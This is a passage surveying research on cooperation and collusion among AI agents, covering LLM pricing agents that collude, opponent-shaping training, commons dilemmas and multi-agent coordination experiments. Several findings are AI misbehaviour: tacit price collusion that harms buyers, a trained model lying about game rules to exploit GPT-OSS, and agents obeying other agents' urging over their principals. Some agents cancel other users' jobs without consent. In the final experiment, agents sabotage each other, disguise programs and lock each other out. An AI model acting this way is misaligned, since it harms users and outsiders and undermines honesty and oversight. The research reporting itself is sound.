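Remedies for collusion, like those for cheating, either instruct agents or change their incentives. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) builds on an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which pairs of GPT-4 sellers charged more than competitive prices without being told to collude. They charged the most when the prompt warned them not to undermine profitability. Adding worries about a price war to an agent's written plans raised its prices further.

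Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is a monopolist's, sellers with the profitability prompt averaged 0.57. A warning that authorities were monitoring the market lowered this to 0.24. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits lowered it to 0.08, although nobody had told them about the penalty. Adding a third seller that priced at random around the old competitive level pushed prices below the new competitive level. Each figure comes from only seven runs, but the penalty's larger effect compared with the warning matches CoopEval's lesson that incentives are more dependable than instructions.

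### Counting the effects on outsiders

The usual reply to the cartel objection is to judge a mechanism by its effects on people outside the agreement. Tewolde proposes asking who benefits and who is harmed, and publishing a "mechanism card" for each design that records its requirements, guarantees, test results and known safety failures. CoopEval's scale doesn't count effects on outsiders. Suppose the two mills raise their profits from 1 to 3 each, while the bakeries pay 4 more for flour and lose another 1 on bread they no longer bake. The mills would score a perfect 1, although the mills and bakeries together would be worse off by 1.

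*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperation, which leaves open who decides what is undesired. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) offers a more specific test, which requires open or implicit communication and harm to at least one party outside the group, as judged by the platform's operator rather than the agents. The test doesn't require secrecy or intent, which is sensible for agents whose intentions are hard to establish.

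But a test of harm to any outsider, taken literally, would rule out too much cooperation. If the bakery and the mill sell better bread by working together, a rival bakery loses customers. The test needs a baseline, such as the prices and quality that buyers would get under ordinary competition. Keppo and Garra could calculate that baseline because they had written the demand equations, but a regulator would have to estimate it.

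The test also applies to particular uses of a mechanism, since one contract service could enforce both honest delivery and a price floor. The service could refuse any term about what the parties charge other people. That would have made the price floors in Anthropic's private channel unenforceable by contract, but it would not have stopped sellers from watching the public listings and matching each other's prices.

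## Training agents to cooperate over the long run

Contracts and mediators change what an agent earns by cooperating. A developer can also change how the agents learn, without changing the game. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the bakery's agent and the mill's agent each learn only from their own rewards, and both usually learn to defect, even if they value the future highly.

### Why independent learners defect

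Suppose both agents begin by choosing at random. Good flour then earns the mill an average of 1.5 a week and the cheap blend earns 3, so the mill's algorithm makes the blend more likely. The bakery's algorithm makes false deductions more likely for the same reason.

The mill would profit from sending good flour if the bakery rewarded it strongly enough. Good flour costs the mill 1.5 this week on average, and a full payment next week is worth 3.5, or 3.15 after discounting at δ = 0.9. The bakery would therefore have to be at least 48 percentage points more likely to pay in full after good flour than after bad. An untrained agent doesn't do this, and ordinary learning gives it no reason to start, because retaliating only against bad flour would help the bakery only by changing what the mill learns later, and the bakery's algorithm treats the mill as a fixed part of the environment.

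Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent of this kind a naive learner. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent received −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs. Impatience can't explain that result, because the discount factor was 0.96, far above the threshold of 0.5 at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation.

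Independent learning does not always end this way. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) cites work in which agents learned the win-stay, lose-shift strategy by training against themselves, starting with optimistic estimates of their rewards.

### Accounting for the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA in "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness". When a LOLA agent learns, it takes into account how well it will do after its partner's next training step. The method began a line of research on opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what its partner learns.

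Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the mill's and the bakery's policies, and V₁ and V₂ the total rewards that each can expect. A naive mill changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, written ∇₁V₁. LOLA adds a second term:

change in θ₁ = α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here α is the size of the mill's training step and η is the assumed size of the bakery's. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the mill gains when the bakery's policy changes, for example by becoming more honest. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in the mill's policy alters the bakery's incentive to change its own. Their product moves the mill towards policies that reward the bakery for honesty, such as shipping good flour only after full payment.

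Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and mostly learned tit for tat. In a separate test, a LOLA agent paired with a naive learner scored −1.28 and its partner scored −1.54. Both did better than naive learners paired with each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

LOLA has practical limits. It needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them. In the game Coins, LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see each other's parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them. LOLA also looks only one training step ahead and assumes its partner is naive. That assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return.

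Later methods optimise over a longer horizon. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) join many games into one long episode, during which the partner updates its policy several times. An agent that maximises its reward over the whole episode has a reason to accept a lower reward in an early game if this teaches its partner to cooperate in later ones. The agent needs a long memory, but it doesn't need to know the partner's parameters or learning rule.

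### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues found a simpler method. They assume that each agent learns to maximise its own expected reward and is more likely to choose an action when it expects more reward from it. The mill can then influence the bakery by changing how much reward the bakery expects from being honest, without simulating a training step.

The method changes one part of a standard policy-gradient update. An action's advantage is how much better its expected result is than the agent's average expectation in that situation. Write Aₜ for the mill's advantage in week t and Bₜ for the bakery's. An ordinary update is proportional to the average, over many games, of

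Σₜ δᵗ Aₜ ∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ).

Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

Aₜ + βδHₜBₜ, where Hₜ = Σ_{k<t} δ^(t−k) Aₖ.

The terms are as follows.

- π₁(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the mill takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to change the mill's parameters to make that action more likely.
- δ is the discount factor.
- Hₜ adds up the mill's advantages in earlier weeks, with recent weeks counting most. It is positive if trade has recently gone better than the mill expected.
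- β sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, the update is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The table shows the effect of the added term alone.

| | The mill's action helps the bakery (B > 0) | The mill's action hurts the bakery (B < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade has gone well for the mill (H > 0)** | Action becomes more likely | Action becomes less likely |
| **Trade has gone badly for the mill (H < 0)** | Action becomes less likely | Action becomes more likely |

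Suppose good flour has an advantage of −2 for the mill and +3 for the bakery, with β = 1 and δ = 0.9. An ordinary update would make the mill less likely to supply good flour, whatever happened before. If the mill's advantage last week was +1, the added term is 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43, and the total of 0.43 makes good flour more likely. If last week's advantage was −1, the total is −4.43 and good flour becomes much less likely. Over many games, such updates produce reciprocity, and Duque and colleagues' agents learned a strategy close to tit for tat.

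They also proved that the added term is zero when both agents play a Nash equilibrium, so it won't disturb stable cooperation. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the method has to steer agents away from defection before they settle into it. For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that adds one such term for each other agent.

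### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models start with habits learned from human text, and many cooperate before any training in games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether those habits survive reinforcement learning. They used three two-player games, each ten rounds long:

- A prisoner's dilemma with the flour payoffs, in which the prompt called the moves A and B and did not name the game.
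- Split No-Comm, in which agents divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know the values. If their claims exceed the supply, they receive items in proportion to their claims.
- Trust-and-Split, in which agents divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The winning hand makes a coin worth 10 to its holder, and the losing hand makes it worth 1. Each agent sends one message, then both make their claims. The game reveals the hands afterwards, so an agent can catch a lie.

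In Trust-and-Split, two agents that always claim all the coins get five each and average 27.5 points. Agents that honestly report their hands and let the winner take all the coins average 50.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, ended up playing greedily in every game. Some Qwen models first improved in the two splitting games and then collapsed. In Trust-and-Split, agents learned to report their hands truthfully but still claim all the coins.

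General training may also weaken cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models before and after developers fine-tuned them. Showing the models more past rounds reduced cooperation in every fine-tuned version, usually by more than in the original model. The fine-tuned models also reacted more strongly to payoffs on average, so part of the change may come from closer attention to the game.

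Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using eight runs per game. The agents also practised against earlier versions of themselves. The table gives average points per round, with the first-named agent's score first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the researchers trained the cooperators to maximise both players' total and the greedy agents to maximise their own.

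| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The trained agents cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy partners. They also took more than an equal share from partners that never retaliated, so their cooperation depends partly on the partner's ability to punish them. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs averaged 2.96 in a smaller set of three runs. If both agents had defected in the last round, they would have averaged at most 2.8, so they apparently did not learn to exploit the fixed ending.

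The averages include some complete failures. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46. The method also failed on another model, Olmo3 7B, whose output became malformed in all three runs, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for it. Removing the added term brought back greedy play in every game. Instructing an untrained model to play tit for tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

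Training also requires each agent's update to use the other's rewards. A mill and a bakery with different owners probably wouldn't share them, but a developer could train copies of one agent in simulation. Once trained, an agent needs only its own observations.

### Training an agent to exploit a fixed partner

A harder test is to train a new agent specifically to beat a finished one. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit GPT-OSS. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get more coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. In the example the paper shows, GPT-OSS's reasoning was about arithmetic and didn't address the possibility that its partner was lying. A single run against GPT-5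 nano had a similar result.

When the partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner instead learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned it the most. The comparison favours the Advantage Alignment agent, which had trained on this game for hundreds of steps while GPT-OSS had not. It still shows that general ability doesn't protect an agent from a weaker one that has trained against it. Each training run against GPT-OSS took about 56 hours on one graphics processor, which a dishonest mill could easily afford.

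### Shaping for cooperation or exploitation

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied agents whose partners were still learning. They trained pairs of agents built on gemma-2-2b-it, a very small open model. One agent in each pair, an ordinary learner, updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, to maximise its total reward across all of them. Its prompt also included a running count of past outcomes, so it could track how its partner was changing.

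| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper most prefers mutual cooperation | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep its partner cooperating, and finally cut it further. The partner ended up earning 0.10 a round, although constant defection would have guaranteed it 1. The shaper succeeded whether its partner initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

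The method was the same in all three games, but whether the shaper helped its partner depended on the shaper's own payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, it gained nothing by exploiting a cooperator, and in the last game, the researchers had raised its reward for mutual cooperation. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but found that in equilibrium the shaper would then cooperate while its partner defected. In the flour trade, a large stake on only one side was dangerous for the same reason.

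Shaping can help agents escape mutual defection, but it can also be used to exploit them. Rather than ban or approve the technique outright, a market operator would do better to examine how it affects the earnings of the shaper and its partners. The bakery's principal can similarly check its agent's earnings with each partner. If the agent averages much less than it could guarantee by always defecting, the principal should stop it from learning from that partner, whatever the cause.

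The results cover one small model choosing between two moves, without conversation. Every shaper faced an ordinary learner, so the experiments didn't test two language-model shapers against each other. Freezing the bakery's parameters would prevent this kind of shaping, but it would also make the bakery a fixed target, as GPT-OSS was. The bakery could still adapt by reading its record.

### Learning to infer a partner's strategy

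That kind of adaptation is central to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). The agents were small sequence models, which choose each move from the history of the current game. They played half their 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from its moves. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other without any special term in the update.

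Weis and colleagues traced the result through three experiments. In the first, an agent trained against varied strategies learned to recognise its partner's strategy and switch to the best reply within a game. In the second, a new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to extort it, since a partner that always looks for the best reply gives in to extortion. In the third, they paired two extortionists and let both keep learning. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and training reinforced the change.

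Cooperation collapsed when agents trained only against another learner, and also when the researchers told them who their partner was. Although reputation works because agents know something about their partners in advance, an agent that already knows its partner's type has less need to respond to how the partner behaves, so the partner has less to gain by behaving well.

The final step used two equally capable extortionists. In the second experiment, only one side could extort, and the outcome was much like that for the ordinary learner facing a shaper. It is therefore doubtful that a strong and a weak trading agent would also arrive at fair cooperation.

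Other recent methods give the agent an explicit model of its partner. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to predict how its partner will respond to each possible action. For its cooperative policy, the agent takes its own expected reward and adds w times the reward it would expect in the partner's position. For its hostile policy, it subtracts that amount instead. In the flour trade, w works like a stake in the partner's profit, so an agent using the cooperative policy cooperates with an honest partner when w is above 2/3.

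The agent switches between the two policies according to a running measure of how much its partner cooperates, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent did. One such agent could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. It never sees its partner's rewards, so it puts itself in the partner's position, which works only if both have the same moves and rank the outcomes in the same way. So far the method handles only two players.

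In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a neural network learn the update rule itself. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own experience, including its partner's visible moves. It ranked first on average in a tournament of shaping methods, and first when methods played against themselves. But when two copies played each other during training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of both payoffs. The rule's cooperation with copies therefore comes partly from direct reward, and is weak evidence that self-interest alone would produce it.

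Shaping could also target a partner's beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proposes this and reports improvements in controlled games, but less reliable results in games with hidden roles. Language-model agents form their beliefs about a partner largely from text, so shaping those beliefs could be hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion or lying.

### Agents that sacrifice too much

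Training can also make agents too cooperative. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented agents giving up success on their own tasks to benefit a group, in one case after repeated urging by other agents.

One possible explanation is group reward. Suppose five agents each have a task, and training rewards every agent with the number of tasks the group completes. An agent with a 60% chance of success loses 0.6 by giving up its own task. It gains overall if this raises the other four agents' chances by more than 15 percentage points each. Under that reward, sacrifice is simply the best move, and the habit could persist when each agent later works for a different principal. (The next section covers rewards designed to make groups resilient.)

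Another explanation is that agents learn to follow instructions. In many systems, one agent coordinates others, and training may reward the others when the coordinator succeeds. An agent can then earn reward by doing what its messages tell it to do, without working out whether this helps the group. It may later obey a stranger's request in the same way. Sociology researcher Or Rubin, of Tel Aviv University, suggests a related cause: developers train models to be agreeable, so other agents can wear them down. Rubin also suggests group reward and the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing as causes, but stresses that all of these are hypotheses.

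The two main explanations, group reward and instruction-following, predict different behavior. An agent shaped by group reward should make a useful sacrifice without being asked and refuse a pointless one even when asked. An agent that follows instructions should make a sacrifice only when asked, whether or not it is useful. The case of repeated urging fits instruction-following better, but the other agents might have succeeded by convincing the agent that the group would benefit. An experiment to distinguish the two explanations would need to vary the request and the benefit separately.

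The remedy depends on the cause. If group reward is the cause, developers could give individual success more weight, or train agents in mixed settings where only some of the other agents are teammates. If instruction-following is the cause, agents need to learn that a request from another agent doesn't carry their principal's authority. Until the problem is fixed, the principal loses out, especially if the agent meets greedy partners like those that exploited the cooperators in Trust-and-Split.

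## Groups of agents under shocks and shared limits

When an agent gives something up for a group, another member may take it. Suppose five bakeries' agents share a vat of sourdough starter that holds up to 100 kg. Each agent takes what its bakery needs during the day, and whatever remains doubles overnight until the vat is full. If the agents take a total of 50 kg a day, the vat always refills, and each bakery can have 10 kg a day indefinitely. If they empty the vat, they get 100 kg once and nothing afterwards. If the chance of continuing to another day is always δ, the group can expect a total of 50/(1 − δ) kg from restraint, which is more than the 100 kg from emptying the vat when δ is above 0.5.

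A single agent faces a harder choice. Arriving first and taking everything gets it 100 kg, while sharing is worth only 10/(1 − δ) to it, so it needs a δ of at least 0.9 to preserve the starter. With n bakeries the threshold is 1 − 1/(2n), which is 0.75 for two and 0.95 for ten. Larger groups need more patient members because each member's share of the future yield shrinks while the amount it could take at once stays the same.

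### Who took the starter?

Now suppose one agent takes 20 kg instead of 10. The next morning the vat holds 80 kg. The other four know that something is wrong, but not who is responsible or whether anyone is. The vat would also hold 80 kg if every agent had taken 10 kg and the starter had grown by only 60% on a cold night.

If the others carry on as before, the vat is empty after three days, and by then the cheat has taken about 53 kg and each of the others about 27 kg. If they retaliate by taking 20 kg each, they empty it a day sooner. They can save the vat by cutting back, but once it has refilled, the cheat will still get 20 kg a day and each of the others 7.5 kg, so the cheat takes what they give up. A bakery that trades with one mill can punish that mill alone, but the sharers would need a meter on the tap before they could fine or exclude the right agent.

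Comparing reports can help when no agent can see everything. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. As that rate increased across tests, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

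The cold night is dangerous even if every agent is honest. If all five keep taking 10 kg, the vat holds 80 kg, then 60, then 20, then nothing. Every agent has taken its fair share, so a cooperation rate would stay at 100% until the starter ran out. Taking 6 kg each for one day would have refilled the vat, and the group would have given up 20 kg in total. A group that can't notice or react to shocks could instead take 8 kg each every day, which would leave enough to survive the cold night but means giving up 10 kg a day.

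### From survival to resilience

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which put language models in a similar position, sharing fisheries, pastures and a polluted river. Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. A 2025 reproduction by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues found that large models could sustain the resource with or without this prompt, while smaller ones needed it. In mixed groups, strong models also led weaker ones to show more restraint, much as instructed copies did for some models in *SODE*.

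Survival rates don't show how far a group fell or how well it recovered. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, proposed a measure that does. They define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to prepare for, withstand and recover from events that threaten its members' joint welfare, and to change in response. To measure it, they run the same group with and without a disruption and compare the two runs:

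J = (t + F·a + G·b)/(t + a + b).

Here t is the time before the disruption, a is the time from the disruption to the lowest point, and b is the time from there to the end. F is the disrupted run's total during the fall, divided by the undisrupted run's total over the same period. G is the same ratio for the recovery. A score of 1 means that the disruption made no difference. (Later papers print a version that multiplies by the durations twice, so an undisturbed run would not score 1.)

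The table applies this to the morning stock in the vat over 20 days, with the cold night after day 10.

| Group's response | Stock from day 11 (kg) | Fall (F) | Recovery (G) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps taking 10 kg each | 80, 60, 20, then 0 | 0.4 over 4 days | 0 over 6 days | 0.58 |
| Takes 4 kg each on day 12, 6 on day 13, then 10 | 80, 60, 80, then 100 | 0.7 over 2 days | 0.975 over 8 days | 0.96 |

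The group that lost its vat still scores 0.58, because the ten days before the cold night count in full. If the cold night had come after day 2, the group would have scored 0.18. Scores are therefore comparable only if the shocks come at the same time.

If a group faces two shocks, the method averages its two scores and multiplies the result by one plus the improvement from the first to the second. A group that scores 0.8 both times gets 0.80, while one that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, so a poor start can raise the total. The method then combines several indicators, such as remaining stock and equality, using the harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull far below the ordinary average: scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.18.

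Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried the measure in Commons Harvest, a simulated orchard in which apples grow back faster when more remain and a tree dies when someone takes its last apple. Reinforcement-learning agents generally coped better than GPT-4 agents when apples suddenly vanished, but GPT-4 agents coped better when two greedy bots joined temporarily. At the mildest level of apple loss, the reinforcement learners scored higher after three shocks than after two. The researchers attribute this to growing tolerance of disruption, but the measure's bonus for improvement could produce the same result without any learning. They also compared each kind of agent with its own undisturbed runs, so a group that ruined its orchard even without disruption could look resilient.

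### People and GPT-4 in the same orchard

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) avoided that last problem by measuring all groups against the same baseline. It compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, with and without communication. A greedy bot harvested throughout every game. One to three times a game, each apple also had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of vanishing, unless it was the only one on its tree. Groups played the nine combinations of frequency and probability in order of difficulty, and the GPT-4 agents carried lessons forward in a written memory.

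People were more resilient than GPT-4 agents at every level of disruption. Talking helped people only a little, because they were already doing well. It helped GPT-4 agents much more, but their scores still dropped when shocks were both frequent and severe. Both people and agents mostly exchanged observations and rarely proposed or discussed agreements, so the benefit probably came from knowing more about the orchard.

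Groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents went about equally long between apples, but the people left more apples and trees, probably because they avoided taking a tree's last apple. GPT-4 groups tended to strip the orchard within 250 time steps, so only people played a harsher version with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. They finished with about 60% of the trees, and groups that could talk scored at least 0.79 in all nine combinations. GPT-4 was already an old model when the study appeared, so the gap doesn't show how current agents would compare with people.

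### Rewarding agents for resilience

A developer could train agents on the resilience score itself, but the score is available only at the end of a run and gives little information about which moves helped. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) turned the score into a step-by-step reward. They recorded 500 runs in which two agents moved at random around one apple tree, ranked the runs by resilience, and fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to the more resilient runs. The function used six features, including the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one.

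Some agents trained only on this reward preserved the apples but ate few of them. The best design added a reward for each apple eaten. The researchers then tested this design under three disruptions: apples vanished, regrowth slowed, and one agent moved at random for 150 steps. Agents with the combined reward took the last apple in 13.2% of runs, far less often than agents trained in the ordinary way, and ate more over the whole run.

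The evidence for resilience itself is weaker. The combined reward scored significantly higher than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a plain reward for eating, but not significantly higher than QMIX, an algorithm that trains agents as a team. In a larger orchard with four agents, the apples ran out in 6 of 50 runs, compared with 25 of 50 under PPO, but the difference in resilience (0.89 versus 0.81) was not significant. The method seems to help prevent collapse, which may be what matters most to anyone who depends on the orchard. It also requires designers to know which features matter, since versions that learned from the raw state did worse.

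### Cooperating without adapting

The five honest bakeries lost their starter because they followed a fair rule without adjusting it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found similar behavior in language models. In their game, each of six players starts with 40 units and gives 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, all players lose their remaining savings with probability p.

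A player that gives its fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the target is met. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group than giving nothing only when p is above 0.5, and at p = 0 a contribution helps nobody.

Huynh and colleagues ran groups of six copies of each model at 11 risk levels from 0 to 1. The best possible average payoff across these levels was 25.5.

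| Model | Units given at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Every model except Grok gave roughly 20 units at every positive level of risk. A very cautious player might do that to keep 20 for certain rather than gamble on 40, but caution can't explain giving 20 when there is no risk. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more at each level of risk, yet their contributions hardly changed from one level to the next.

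The prompt never stated the player's goal, which partly explains these results. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at a risk of 10%. With that addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded to the size of the risk, giving 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

Gemini's and Grok's groups reached the target every time, but Grok's kept contributing long after the pool was full and earned a quarter as much as Gemini's. Qwen's groups looked cooperative for nine rounds, but almost every player gave nothing in the last round, and the pool fell short of the target.

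A group with a perfect record can still fail often when one member is replaced. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because five players giving exactly their share can't cover even one missing payment of 2. Groups of Claude or Grok players gave more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target with Qwen as a member. As with the vat, a group can survive by keeping a margin or by noticing the shortfall and adjusting, but the Gemini players did neither.

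Competition between models can make this worse. Agents in a group share the same pool and the same risk, so one that gives less earns more than its partners, unless the loss is certain and leaves them all with nothing. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copied more successful ones. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen did best, and at a risk of 90% the group met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In populations of 30, with groups drawn at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. An operator that replaces the lowest earner in each small team could therefore select for agents that give less.

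### One agent for each user

Agents with different users already share resources. For example, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) point out in *Worse Together* that a DoorDash tool lets several people's agents fill one shared cart. They tested whether such groups do better with a separate agent for each user or with one coordinator for everyone. They used four environments and up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

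The table gives results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in that order. The agents in each team could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up that slot got a new one.

| Shared resource | Separate agents | One coordinator | Most effective remedy | Result with remedy |
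|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% | A team lead told to rank jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% | A lead, a stated priority order and dropping the last item | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% | Stricter booking instructions | 95.3%, 91.8% |
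| Group orders and bookings | About half as successful as the coordinator | – | No checkout until the agent has read its messages, plus notes on items and acknowledgements from their owners | Rescued 79% and 72% of failed runs |

In the computing environment, agents in larger teams were less likely to act at all. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of 4 but only 10% in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share was 82% in the smaller teams and 25% in the larger ones. The budget couldn't cover every job, and no agent was responsible for deciding which jobs to drop. Adding an agent with no jobs of its own to make that decision helped, though less so in the largest teams.

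Other agents intervened too readily. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times a run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.6 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value in total, but that doesn't help a user whose job was cancelled, and users who expect interference might start guarding their share of the budget.

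More communication was not always better. In the clinic, agents could also share information through patient notes and the calendar. With four of the five models, teams that couldn't message each other did as well as or better than teams that could. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. Opus 5 agents often had the facts they needed but booked urgent patients on a later day to avoid displacing a routine appointment. This explains why firm instructions worked so well in the clinic.

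In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in only 47% to 67% of runs. Letting only a team lead check out didn't help, because the lead could also order too early. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed runs for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5, while simply trying again fixed 46% and 30%. Adding the notes and acknowledgements fixed somewhat more, but the extra gain is small enough that it could be chance.

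A coordinator has the advantage that it sees every request at once and doesn't represent any one party. But five competing bakeries might not want to tell one agent how much starter they need, or trust it to divide the vat. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that groups that form on their own may have no leader. A check built into the shared platform, like the one on checkout, doesn't require users to agree on a leader, although somebody must still control the platform.

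### Agents that think alike

A shared resource is especially vulnerable when every agent uses the same strategy. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they all began checking for openings up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Checking this often might have worked for one agent if the others had done something else.

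Working in parallel is easier when agents don't depend on each other. Anthropic gave 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266. Separate agents with assigned places to search found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. Around half of the group's finds were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient, so much of the group's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to look.

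Building one product together was harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours making a fantasy game, and every version was bad. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often edited the same files, then abandoned their changes when the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because they stayed out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited the same files and still merged their work. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, whereas appointing a team lead made more of a difference in the computing environment. A lead may help more with ranking jobs than with design.

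Groups can also agree too soon. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts, however, was almost always right.

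### Incompatible instructions

In the last of Anthropic's experiments, no division of the resource could satisfy every agent. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, disguised their own programs and shut each other out of the system.

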